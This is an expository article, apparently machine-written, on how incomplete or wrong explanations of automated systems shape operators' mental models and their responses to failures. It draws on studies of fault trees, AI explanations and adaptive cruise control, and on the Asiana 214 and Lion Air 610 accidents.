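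Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein attributed the effect to availability, the tendency to judge things as likely when they come to mind easily. A cause that is missing from the page is less likely to come to mind. Edward Hirt and John Castellan disputed this in 1988, arguing that the branches were ambiguous, so people could move a specific fault to a different branch without forgetting it. For instance, someone who sees no branch for the starting system might count a bad cable between the battery and the starter as a battery problem. In the same year, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found a similar bias in hospitality managers and defended availability as a cause. Readers may also reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the important causes.

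Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later treated the effect as part of a more general pattern. According to their support theory (1994), people judge the probability of a description of an event rather than of the event itself, and they give a vague description such as "all other problems" a lower probability than the combined total they give the specific causes it covers.

The dispute matters for operators because the explanations predict different behaviour. A driver who counted the bad cable as a "battery" problem will still look at the cable, but one who never thought of the cable may replace the battery and be surprised when the car still won't start. The experiment recorded only estimates, so it cannot show which driver is more typical. It does suggest that ending a list with "other causes" does little to make up for the causes left out.

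### When the explanation itself is false

In all these experiments, people could go wrong without reading anything false. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) instead studied a loss of soundness, by testing the effect of wrong explanations. In the experiment, 160 people in the United States classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six alone, then twelve in one of four conditions, then another six alone. In three of the conditions, they received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was always correct. One of these groups saw only the advice, another also saw a correct explanation, and the third also saw a wrong one.

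According to *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), the journal version of the study, the wrong explanations pointed to things visible in the photograph but justified the answer with features of the other styles. Participants could not expose them simply by checking whether a feature was in the photograph.

At the end, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions against a reference text, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders.

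| Condition | Accuracy on the twelve photographs | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Working alone afterwards, people who had read wrong explanations classified fewer buildings correctly than people who had read correct ones, but the result is borderline (p = 0.043, or 0.085 after correcting for multiple comparisons). Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect and write of a notable decline in what people could do alone, which is too strong. The people who had read wrong explanations did about as well as those who had received only advice. They also did better than those who had worked without AI, presumably because they had seen twelve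 buildings with the right label.

The descriptions are better evidence of damage. People who had read wrong explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had received only advice, and the difference remained significant after the correction (p = 0.046). The first group had apparently learned some of the false reasons along with the true labels. A control-room worker who learned false reasons might manage well while the system's advice was correct, then make mistakes by relying on those reasons when the advice was wrong.

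Wrong explanations also did harm while participants still had the AI's help. Those who read them were the most likely to reject correct advice in favour of their own wrong answer. Spitzer and colleagues take this as a sign of over-reliance on the AI, which is odd, since these participants were overriding it. A supervisor who did the same would be intervening unnecessarily, rejecting a correct decision because the explanation for it was wrong.

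The false information in this experiment was on the screen, so an architect reading the explanations could have removed it. That isn't possible when an explanation omits something and the reader supplies the false part. The experiment cannot show whether unsound or incomplete explanations do more harm, because no group received true but deliberately incomplete ones. Its explanations were also about buildings, whereas those given to operators are mostly about the system itself.

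### Why the gaps go unnoticed

A reader who noticed an omission could ask about it or look it up. But a causal explanation always leaves something out, because it could go further back or into more detail, so an omission alone can't make it seem incomplete. In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani proposed that people judge completeness by whether the explanation fits together as a single sequence of events.

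Suppose an operator reads that low coolant flow made a reactor heat up, and that the heat made the controller cut the feed. The operator can imagine this causal chain as one series of events. If the operator instead reads that low coolant flow and high pressure each caused the cut, they have to imagine two separate possibilities. The theory predicts that the chain will seem more complete than this explanation, or than one in which a single cause has two separate effects.

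Korman and Khemlani asked online participants to imagine they were teachers grading students' explanations from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). The explanations were about invented things, such as why a factory device called a Zindo narrows an aperture. In the first experiment, with 51 people, explanations with a two-step causal chain averaged 3.56, those with two causes of one effect averaged 3.02, and those with one cause and two effects averaged 2.84. In a second experiment, with 50 people, the averages were 3.26, 2.83 and 2.64, in the same order.

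The participants knew nothing about Zindos, so they could judge the explanation only by its form. If operators judge explanations the same way, a tidy chain that omits a second cause will seem more complete to them than an untidy account that includes it. Language models' written reasons usually follow a single route to the answer, so they may seem complete too.

The effect is fairly modest, though. In the second experiment, the chains scored only just above the midpoint of the scale, so people hardly thought them complete. In the first, one-step chains ("A causes C") averaged 2.71, although the theory predicted that they would seem complete because they need only one sequence. Korman and Khemlani then made an exception for explanations with a single cause. People who know the equipment may judge differently, because they have some idea of what should be there.

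Another reason is that people overestimate how well they understand the things around them. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, cylinder locks and flush toilets. Participants then wrote a step-by-step account of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the devices had shown them what they did not know.

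Ratings fell much less for knowledge of procedures or of facts such as capital cities. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people confuse what they can see in a device with what they know about it. With the lock in front of them, they can work out some of the mechanism, and they mistake this for having already understood it. An explanation, unlike the name of a capital city, also has no obvious end, so it is hard for people to notice where their knowledge stops.

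In *I think I get your point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik, Malin Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in AI explanations. In two studies, one with 40 people and another with 107 crowd workers, they gave non-technical users feature attributions for individual predictions and left them to work out how the model behaved in general. The users' sense of understanding declined once the researchers examined it. Xuan and colleagues note that these users had inferred overall rules from explanations that each covered a single case.

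The same could happen to an operator who has read the reasons for fifty decisions by a plant controller. The reasons may all be true, and the operator may feel strongly that they know the controller. But reasons from normal production contain little about how it behaves during start-up, and the operator's routine work is unlikely to expose the gap. Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered the gaps in their own understanding only because they had to write an explanation.

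An early misunderstanding of a system can also survive experience that contradicts it. Kulesza and colleagues cite a field study in which Joe Tullio and others examined software that predicted when office workers would be available. When the software behaved in ways that contradicted users' idea of how it worked, users often tried to fit the behaviour into that idea.

### Pairing explanations

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, doubt that disclaimers are enough to stop people from wrongly filling in what an explanation leaves out. An explanation of one patient's diabetes risk, for example, could include a disclaimer that glucose mattered most for this patient and may not for others. But any explanation leaves out so much that a full list of omissions would overwhelm the reader. A disclaimer also tells people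 what not to conclude without giving them the information they wanted, and it helps only if they understand it and can apply it.

One proposal is to add a second explanation that covers what people are most likely to get wrong about the first. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of heart attack, and a feature attribution gives cholesterol the largest share. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual could show that a small reduction in blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. A patient who saw only the counterfactual might think blood pressure and exercise are the most important factors, which the attribution corrects.

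To compare possible pairs, the proposal defines H(X) as the amount of intelligible information in explanation X and I(X;Y) as the amount that X and Y share. The information that Y adds to X is then:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X;Y)

Xuan and colleagues prefer to pair a counterfactual with an explanation that moderately overlaps it, such as an attribution for the same case. They reject decision rules, which add little because they largely repeat what the counterfactual already shows. They also reject an overall ranking of feature importance, which repeats almost none of it, because readers may be unable to connect a ranking for the whole model with a change to one person's prediction. This amends the earlier paper's suggestion to pair counterfactuals with feature importance.

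The formulas are less precise than they look, because H depends on factors such as the number of features and the explanation's length and layout, and there is no agreed way to combine these into one number. The proposal also doesn't specify how much overlap is enough. For now, the useful part is the procedure, in which a designer writes down what an explanation leaves open, finds out which of those gaps people fill wrongly, and supplies the missing information.

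User tests, including a comparison with plain disclaimers, have not been done yet. Even a well-chosen pair of explanations can leave out important information. For example, an attribution and a counterfactual for the plant controller would both describe how it reached one score, so an operator could study both without learning that its engineers had never tuned it for start-up.

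## What drivers were told about cruise control, and how they reacted when it failed

Researchers can use adaptive cruise control to study each step from explanation to intervention. They can describe the same system in two ways, test what drivers believe afterwards, and then have a simulated car fail to detect something in the road. The participants are ordinary drivers doing a familiar task, so they represent operators better than crowd workers answering questions about a bar chart do. Drivers who received a fuller description started out with a better understanding of the system, but it is less clear whether they also stepped in sooner when it failed.

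### Three descriptions of one system

In an experiment that Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems published in 2013, 51 drivers used the same simulated cruise control after reading one of three descriptions. The correct description included the system's limits. The idealised one left out the problems the drivers would meet, and the overcritical one added problems that never occurred. According to Beggiato's 2014 dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, 17 drivers read each description, and everyone drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks.

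Throughout each drive, participants also worked on a visual task unrelated to driving. Beggiato reasoned that drivers who expected trouble would do less of it, so he used their completion rate to measure their awareness.

| Description | Trust in the system and acceptance of it | Awareness of risky situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers cut back on the visual task when a risky situation arose |
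| Idealised | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers cut back only after they had met the problem once |
| Overcritical | Started lower, then rose | Awareness of the invented problems had dropped by the second drive |

With experience, the mental models of all three groups converged on that of the correctly informed drivers. This corrected most of what the idealised description got wrong, but the drivers who had read it kept losing trust. By then they knew roughly what the correctly informed drivers knew about an identical system, so their loss of trust probably came from the surprise itself.

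Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, found something similar with highly automated driving. A malfunction lowered drivers' trust unless the system was highly transparent, but the lost trust returned as they kept driving. Beggiato's drivers did not regain their trust, possibly because they repeated the same route with the same system and could run into the same undisclosed problems again.

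Beggiato's experiment also compared drivers who read false statements with drivers who read an incomplete description, which the study of wrong explanations for building styles did not do. The false warnings lowered trust only at first, while the omissions did lasting harm. These false warnings all erred on the side of caution, so the result doesn't show that unsound explanations are generally safer than incomplete ones. A false claim that the car stops for everything would presumably have done much more harm.

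The awareness results matter more for safety than the trust results. Drivers who had read the idealised description became wary of a problem only after encountering it, and on a real road the first encounter may cause a crash. But although doing less of a side task suggests that drivers are ready to intervene, it does not show how soon or how hard they would brake.

### One limit out of three

*The Impact of a Priori Information on Drivers' Mental Models* (2024) reports a simulator experiment that did measure interventions. The 45 drivers used a car that combined partial and conditional automation. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. With conditional automation, the driver can do something else until the car signals them to take over.

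One group was told all three requirements for switching the system on and all three limits they would meet during the half-hour drive. The other group was told only one of each. The drive improved the second group's mental models until they were about as good as the first group's had been before it.

Full information also helped drivers rely on the automation. Although the omission had affected what drivers believed, it apparently did not affect how they intervened, since full information made no difference to how quickly or how well they took over.

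### When the car did not react

Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, did find an effect on interventions. They worked with the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, and wanted two groups of drivers who differed sharply in what they knew about adaptive cruise control.

The researchers first gave 231 people a four-question quiz. Anyone with no more than one right answer could join the less-informed group, and those with three or four could join the better-informed group. The researchers excluded the 91 people who got two right.

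Training then increased the difference in what the two groups knew about the system. The less-informed drivers saw a few slides on how to switch it on, set the speed and switch it off. The better-informed drivers saw diagrams and explanations of how the system works and where it fails. During a 20-minute practice drive, a researcher also answered the better-informed drivers' questions in detail but gave the others only basic instructions.

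The final sample had 39 drivers in each group. On a knowledge test before the main drive, the better-informed group averaged 93% and the less-informed group 66%. The gap was much wider on the system's limits (92% against 47%) than on its functions (94% against 79%). Most of the questions about limits were true-or-false, so 47% is not much better than guessing. Even so, 36 of the 39 less-informed drivers said that taking part had improved their knowledge of the system's functions and limits.

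The main drive lasted about 40 minutes and included six difficult situations. One needed no intervention, and the researchers dropped another because the simulated cruise control behaved inconsistently in it. The table shows the other four. In most of them, traffic in the next lane made it hard to swerve around the obstacle.

| Situation | What the cruise control did | Who switched it off | Collisions |
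| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car ahead changes lane and reveals a slow motorcycle | Ignored the motorcycle and accelerated to about 113 km/h | More of the better-informed drivers | 5 less-informed drivers, 2 better-informed |
| The car ahead drifts towards the hard shoulder | Lost track of it and accelerated to about 113 km/h | Similar shares of both groups | 1 better-informed driver |
| The car ahead changes lane and reveals a work zone | Did not react | Nearly everyone | None |
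| The car ahead changes lane and reveals a car doing about 48 km/h | Detected the car and slowed down | More of the better-informed drivers | None reported |

In the three situations where the cruise control did not react, better-informed drivers who switched it off tended to do so sooner, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). They also stayed further away from the obstacle (p = 0.04). Gaspar and colleagues present the times and distances only in graphs, so it is hard to say how large these differences were in seconds or metres. The better-informed group had fewer collisions, but eight collisions are far too few to tell whether the extra knowledge was the reason.

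These timings exclude everyone who left the cruise control on, including drivers who avoided the obstacle by changing lane. Less-informed drivers were also slower to change lane, but not significantly (p = 0.11). Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, later addressed the exclusion by timing each driver's first response in the same drives, whether braking or turning the wheel by more than five degrees. By this measure, the better-informed group was significantly faster in all three situations.

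When the cruise control did slow for the car ahead, the groups took about the same time to switch it off (p = 0.57). Sixteen less-informed drivers left it on, compared with nine better-informed ones. Leaving it on was not dangerous because the cruise control was working, and Gaspar and colleagues are reluctant to call either choice safer.

The better-informed drivers probably did respond faster when the system failed to react. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the explanation made them faster, because the researchers did not assign drivers to the groups at random. Eighteen of the better-informed drivers had driven a car with adaptive cruise control before, compared with three of the others. Their faster responses could have come from that experience, from the training, or from whatever makes some people interested in how their cars work. Gaspar and colleagues acknowledge that they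 cannot separate what drivers already knew from what the training added.

The researchers also report that drivers with higher test scores switched the system off sooner, with correlations of −0.31 to −0.36 in the three situations. Scores accounted for about 10 to 13% of the variation in switch-off times. But the correlations combine two groups that the researchers had chosen and trained to be different, so this result does not solve the problem.

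### Expecting, waiting and looking

Gaspar and colleagues favour the explanation that less-informed drivers were delayed because they did not know what the car would do and lost time finding out. Poor knowledge can also delay drivers by leading them to believe, falsely, that the car is about to brake. A car approaching a motorway work zone at 89 km/h covers about 25 metres in each second of waiting.

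Gaspar and colleagues compare this with an earlier study by Trent Victor and others, in which some drivers of a highly automated car looked at an object in the road several seconds before hitting it but did not respond. Inattention alone therefore cannot explain why they failed to act.

Attention probably plays some part, though. Benson, But and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced vehicle technology*, studied 78 people driving with adaptive cruise control in a simulator. They may well have been the same 78, since Gaspar and Carney were co-authors. Early on, during normal driving, people with more accurate mental models looked at the road ahead more often. The accuracy of their mental models had less effect on where they looked while using the system's controls.

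This fits Beggiato's finding that correctly informed drivers put the side task aside when trouble was likely. Knowing the limits may help partly because drivers are already watching when the anomaly begins. If so, an experiment that measures only the reaction to a hazard misses part of the benefit. Knowing the limits may also affect where drivers use the system. Gaspar and colleagues cite a study by Dickie and Boyle in which people who were unaware or unsure of adaptive cruise control's limits were more likely to use it on winding roads.

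### Why the experiments disagree about interventions

The experiment with partial and conditional automation found no effect on takeovers, while Gaspar and colleagues found slower reactions among less-informed drivers. The most plausible reason is a difference in warnings. A conditionally automated car is supposed to alert the driver to take over when it reaches a limit. If the car in that experiment did so, drivers did not need to know the limit in advance. The cruise control that Gaspar and colleagues programmed carried on or sped up, and they describe no alarm, so drivers had to realise for themselves that the car was not going to brake.

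The differences between Gaspar's situations partly support this. Knowledge seems to have mattered most with the motorcycle, a small object that the car accelerated towards. A work zone is hard to miss, and nearly everyone in both groups switched the system off there, though the better-informed drivers still responded a little sooner. When the cruise control began to slow for the car ahead, the groups' timing did not differ.

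Besides the warnings, another possible reason is how the groups were formed. The conditional-automation experiment formed its two groups by varying the information, whereas Gaspar and colleagues chose people who already differed and then trained them differently. Gaspar's groups would probably have differed more from each other than the other experiment's two groups did, even if the information had been the same in both experiments.

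The sample was also small. With 45 drivers in two groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect, so a moderate delay could easily have gone unnoticed. Drivers also learn during the experiment. Beggiato's drivers became wary of an undisclosed problem after meeting it once, so if people face the same limit several times, averaging over all their takeovers will dilute any effect on the first.

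A better test would randomly assign drivers to receive complete or incomplete information, and to experience a failure with or without a warning. If warnings explain why the two existing studies' results differ, incomplete information should delay drivers' reactions only when there is no warning. If it delays them equally in both cases, the results probably differ because of the studies' groups or size.

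In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) had 26 people, some of whom already used adaptive cruise control, drive once with the system and once without it. Each time, they came upon a stopped vehicle in their motorway lane. The risk of a collision was higher with the system than without it, for both existing users and newcomers.

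Among the existing users, beliefs about what the system would do in this situation had a strong negative correlation with the safety margins they kept, presumably because a high score meant the driver believed the car would cope. Trust in the system had no effect on how people drove. This suggests that a driver's belief about the specific limit is worth measuring separately from their general attitude. However, the study did not vary what anyone had read, and the correlation is imprecise because it is based on only some of 26 people.

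### What drivers learn by using the system

Most drivers learn about their cars by driving them. If they soon discovered the limits of adaptive cruise control this way, a gap in the manual would matter only for a few weeks. Carney and colleagues tested whether they do, using people who had recently bought their first car with the system. Thirty-seven owners completed six months of the study, taking essentially the same knowledge test six times and rating their confidence in their answers.

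| Average score | First week | After six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Its limits | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Owners understood the basic functions almost from the start. Their knowledge of the limits improved by about eight points, not quite a statistically significant change (p = 0.07), but their confidence clearly rose. The better-informed group in the earlier study scored 92% on limits after slides and a short practice drive, although those drivers had started ahead.

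Individual owners varied widely around these averages. Carney and colleagues sorted them into four groups by their final scores and confidence. The largest group, 12 people, averaged 67% on the test but rated their confidence at 90%. Over the six months, their scores fell by 3.6 points while their confidence rose by 18.5. Another seven owners ended with low scores and low confidence. The remaining 18 improved considerably.

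Some of this pattern is an artefact of sorting people by their final scores, which puts many of those who happened to do well on the last test into the "improved" groups and those who had a bad day into the others. The owners also had different cars, and adaptive cruise control varies between makers, so some answers that the researchers marked wrong may have been right for the owner's own car. Still, it is worrying that a third of the owners finished the study confident but often mistaken.

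Twenty-seven of the owners then drove the same simulator route as the earlier groups. On average, they reacted faster than the less-informed drivers and more slowly than the better-informed ones. They did about as well as the better-informed group when the car ahead drifted towards the shoulder, but were significantly slower in the motorcycle situation.

Among the owners, test scores did not predict reaction times in any of the three situations. Carney and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, which is reasonable, since 27 people are too few to reliably detect correlations as weak as those in the earlier study. The correlation reappeared when they combined the owners with the two earlier groups, but this again reflects differences between the groups. There is still little evidence that scoring a few more points on the test would make a given driver react faster.

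The situations drivers encounter seem to matter more than how long they drive. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* (2023), Anuj Pradhan and colleagues studied 16 people who had never used adaptive cruise control. Each made four simulator drives about a week apart. The researchers randomly assigned them to face either only routine difficulties, such as slow vehicles ahead, or rare ones as well, such as a car straddling two lanes.

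Drivers who encountered the rare events understood the system better after every session than the other group, which needed all four sessions to reach the level these drivers reached after one. The study had only 16 participants, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but random assignment makes it more likely that the rare events themselves improved drivers' understanding.

On real roads, rare events are a slow way to learn. Suppose a certain limit arises at random, once in every 100 hours of cruise-control use on average. The chance that a driver meets it at least once in t hours is:

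P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/100)

The chance of meeting the hypothetical limit takes about 69 hours to reach 50%, but drivers settle on their view of the system much sooner. Beggiato had 15 newcomers read the owner's manual and then drive the same real route ten times over two months. Their learning, trust and acceptance rose steeply at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours. By then, the chance of having met the limit is only 3.4%.

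These drivers had read about the limits, but the ones they did not experience tended to drop out of their mental models. In the simulator, the invented problems in the overcritical description had faded in the same way. Forgetting helped there because the warnings were false. But to a driver, a false warning looks much the same as a true warning about a rare limit, because in both cases nothing happens. Beggiato concluded that giving drivers more information is better in the long run, and he recommended periodic reminders of the limits. The reminders seem essential, since drivers may soon forget a limit they read about once and never encounter.

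Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers had a more accurate mental model of the system after it failed in the encounter with the stopped vehicle, but trusted it as much as before. *Designer Driving* (Kazi and colleagues, 2007) studied longer use, with 15 people driving for ten days with cruise control that was 100%, 50% or 0% reliable. Reliability influenced trust, which rose among people with the reliable system, but there were signs that drivers' trust still did not match the reliability they had experienced.

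Newer systems that steer as well as control speed leave some drivers with similar gaps in understanding. Salehi and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about one such system, Tesla's Autopilot. Most participants' early mental models matched how the system worked, but some misunderstood its limits in city driving. The interviews show where training might help, but not how those drivers would react if the car missed something.

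Experience may be even less reliable for learning the limits of AI systems that fail irregularly. The simulated cruise control in the American studies failed to respond to the motorcycle every time, so one encounter was enough to reveal the limit. If a learned system instead had a 90% chance of detecting each motorcycle, independently of the others, 59% of drivers would see it detect all of the first five. Those drivers would have good reason to believe that it always detects motorcycles.

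## How a wrong mental model misdirects the response to an anomaly

A driver who brakes late for a motorcycle may have noticed it late, expected the car to slow down on its own, or pressed a button that did nothing. In each case the driver lacked different knowledge, so it helps to divide the response to an anomaly into steps and ask what the operator needs to know at each one.

### Four steps and five errors

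To respond to an anomaly, an operator has to notice it, diagnose it, choose an action and check that the action worked. Operators notice an anomaly by comparing what the system is doing with what it should be doing according to their mental model. They diagnose it by choosing among the causes they can think of. To choose an action, they have to know which control affects the faulty part in its present state. To check the action, they have to predict what will happen if it has worked.

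The chemical plant's controller from earlier shows how one missing fact can lead to each of five errors.

| Step | What nobody told the operator | What the operator does | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | The controller goes into standby after a power dip | Sees a steady feed, assumes that all is well and leaves it alone | No intervention |
| Noticing | The controller is unreliable during start-up | Sees the reactor heating up and waits for the controller to cut the feed | A late intervention |
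| Noticing | The controller restores the feed ten minutes after a cut | Takes the returning feed for a fault and shuts the plant down | A needless intervention |
| Diagnosing | Coolant flow is one of the inputs | Replaces a temperature probe when the coolant sensor has stuck | An intervention aimed at the wrong cause |
| Choosing an action | A manual valve setting lasts only until the next control cycle | Closes the valve by hand, and the controller reopens it | An intervention through the wrong control |

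The table has no row for checking because checking mostly determines how long the other errors last. An operator who closes the valve and watches the flow will discover the mistake within one control cycle, but one who turns to another alarm may not discover it at all.

Errors in diagnosis also use up time. Suppose noticing takes n minutes, each round of diagnosing, acting and checking takes r minutes, and the operator needs k rounds to find something that works. The total time is then:

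T = n + k × r

Suppose a reactor will reach its safety limit in ten minutes, the operator takes two minutes to notice the anomaly, and each attempt to diagnose and fix it takes three. An operator who is right on the second attempt finishes after eight minutes, but one who needs a third finishes after eleven, which is too late. An operator can therefore notice a problem promptly and still intervene too late because of a wrong diagnosis. If the operator hasn't thought of the true cause, as with the shortened fault tree, the extra attempts are spent on the wrong causes.

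### What pilots did not know about their automation

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) tested 20 airline pilots on the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, a set of computers that can fly a programmed route and control height, speed and thrust. Fourteen of the pilots averaged about 1,000 hours of experience with such automation, and the other six had nearly finished their training on the aircraft.

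Each pilot flew a 60-minute simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers wrote the scenario so that every pilot would encounter situations that an earlier survey and observations of training had suggested were troublesome. An instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic controller, and an observer recorded what the pilots did. At quiet moments, the pilots also answered questions about situations that the simulator could not conveniently produce.

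Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse in less common situations.

| Situation | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | Below 64 knots, the autothrottle will push the thrust levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 16 of 20 left out disconnecting it |
| Leaving the automatic approach mode to avoid other traffic | Only three methods work once the aircraft is following the radio beams to the runway | 7 knew no method, and 7 others proposed at least one that would not work |
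| Starting the automatic approach | The aircraft will not descend unless the pilot first selects a lower altitude | 8 of 20 skipped this and were surprised when it did not descend |
| Losing the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent path | The aircraft carries on descending at its current rate, and some symbols disappear from the display | Some took several minutes to notice |

The abandoned take-off is an error in choosing an action. Pulling the levers back is the right idea, but it has a lasting effect only above 64 knots, when the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Below that speed, the effect is brief. Several pilots also thought pressing the approach button again would switch off the approach mode, a mistake that would lose them time if another aircraft were close.

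The glideslope failure was hard to notice because the display signalled it by removing symbols, so pilots had to remember which symbols should be there. Only 54% of the pilots could then say what the failure would lead to, and 15% knew how the consequences would differ below 1,500 feet.

Sarter and Woods also found that pilots did not always use what they knew. They judged that 13 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during take-off. Another three did understand, but left out the disconnection until asked about it directly. A more complete manual would not have helped those three, who had what Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge, meaning that a person can recite a fact but fails to apply it when it matters.

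Experience did not seem to fill the gaps in pilots' knowledge. Experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three tasks, and the abandoned take-off was not one of them, although with just six trainees the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. After the flight, one participant remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." Experienced pilots may rarely discover such gaps because they can manage most flights with a few familiar methods.

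The high error rates partly reflect the choice of situations, so they do not measure how often pilots would mishandle anomalies in general. The pilots also described how they would abandon a take-off but did not perform the procedure. Two who were unsure about disconnecting the autothrottle said they would hold the levers back by hand, which might have worked. The researchers also did not compare pilots who had learned from different manuals. Their study is good evidence that gaps in a mental model lead to wrong plans, but it provides little evidence about whether incomplete explanations caused those gaps.

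### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that was not controlling speed

In some accidents, investigators traced a gap in operators' understanding to what they had been told. On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 lost speed on its approach to San Francisco and struck the seawall. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

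The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus captain still training on the 777. SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* reports that he selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change.

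The word HOLD appeared in green on the display in front of each pilot. But according to the aviation safety magazine HindSight (2014), the pilot flying did not see it and did not know that he had just stopped the autothrottle from controlling thrust. Many of the other Boeing 777 pilots the investigators interviewed did not know this could happen either.

The crew nearly restored speed control without meaning to. The 777's autothrottle resumes controlling speed when the autopilot and both pilots' flight directors (displays that guide the pilot's steering) are off. Some pilots habitually switched both flight directors off and on again. The NTSB noted that this informal practice was not in the 777's operations and training manuals. On this approach, the pilot flying called for the flight director to be off, but the two flight directors were never off at the same time.

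At about 500 feet, the aircraft was descending with the engines at idle at 1,200 feet per minute, a rate that would bring it to the ground in 25 seconds. At 90 feet, with the airspeed at 110 knots, the monitoring pilot called "speed" and added thrust, which was the right action but came too late.

The NTSB's probable causes included the crew's mismanagement of the descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. It also found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described the complex autothrottle and autopilot systems inadequately, and listed this as a contributing factor. NTSB (2014) recommended that the FAA require Boeing to improve the 777's documentation and training on autothrottle modes.

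According to the pilots' association AOPA, both Asiana pilots expected the autothrottle to prevent a dangerous loss of speed, so they turned their attention elsewhere. AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014) quotes Boeing's argument that the crew had "numerous cues", both visual and tactile, that speed was falling, thrust was wrong and the aircraft was too low. Boeing was right that a pilot can read an airspeed indicator without understanding the autothrottle, but the pilots' false belief gave them less reason to check the indicator, which could have corrected that belief.

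### Lion Air 610: a function missing from the manual

Unlike the Asiana crew, who knew they had an autothrottle, the pilots of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, had no information about the function that was pushing their aircraft's nose down. This function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, the head of KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, said neither the flight manual nor crew training had included information about MCAS.

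On 29 October 2018, the sensor was miscalibrated, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after take-off from Jakarta. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) says that the captain successfully countered the movements more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

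Pilots can counter MCAS with the electric trim switches, which move the stabiliser back. Each correction worked, which may be why the captain kept trimming. But MCAS could push the nose down again a few seconds after a pilot stopped, so the crew were undoing its effect without removing the cause. The checklist for a runaway stabiliser would have led them to two cutout switches that stop both MCAS and the electric trim, but the first officer did not follow it.

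*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that Boeing had assumed a crew would deal correctly with an MCAS malfunction within three seconds, although the pilots did not know MCAS existed. KNKT concluded that the lack of guidance on MCAS made it harder for crews to respond properly, according to *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (The Jakarta Post, 2019).

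KNKT, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, referred to interactions "which the flight crew did not understand or know how to resolve". That conclusion fits the crew's actions. But nobody survived to explain what the crew had thought, so anyone reconstructing their mental model has to rely on the flight recorders. Several false beliefs could have led to the same trim inputs.

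A different crew had faced the same failure in the same aircraft on its previous flight, also without having been told about MCAS. According to the NTSB, after countering several movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain moved the cutout switches to CUTOUT, then back to NORMAL, and the problem returned almost immediately. He moved them back to CUTOUT, and the crew landed safely.

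Switching the power back on confirmed that the automatic trim was responsible, though the captain could not have said which function was causing the problem. He only needed a functional mental model, in which the cutout switches stop unwanted trim.

The second crew might also have known what had worked the day before if the first crew had recorded it. Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces KNKT's finding that the log did not mention the continuous stall warning or the use of the runaway-stabiliser checklist. This made it harder for the maintenance staff and the next crew to take the right action. The accident crew also lacked information about MCAS because the manual left it out.

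### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

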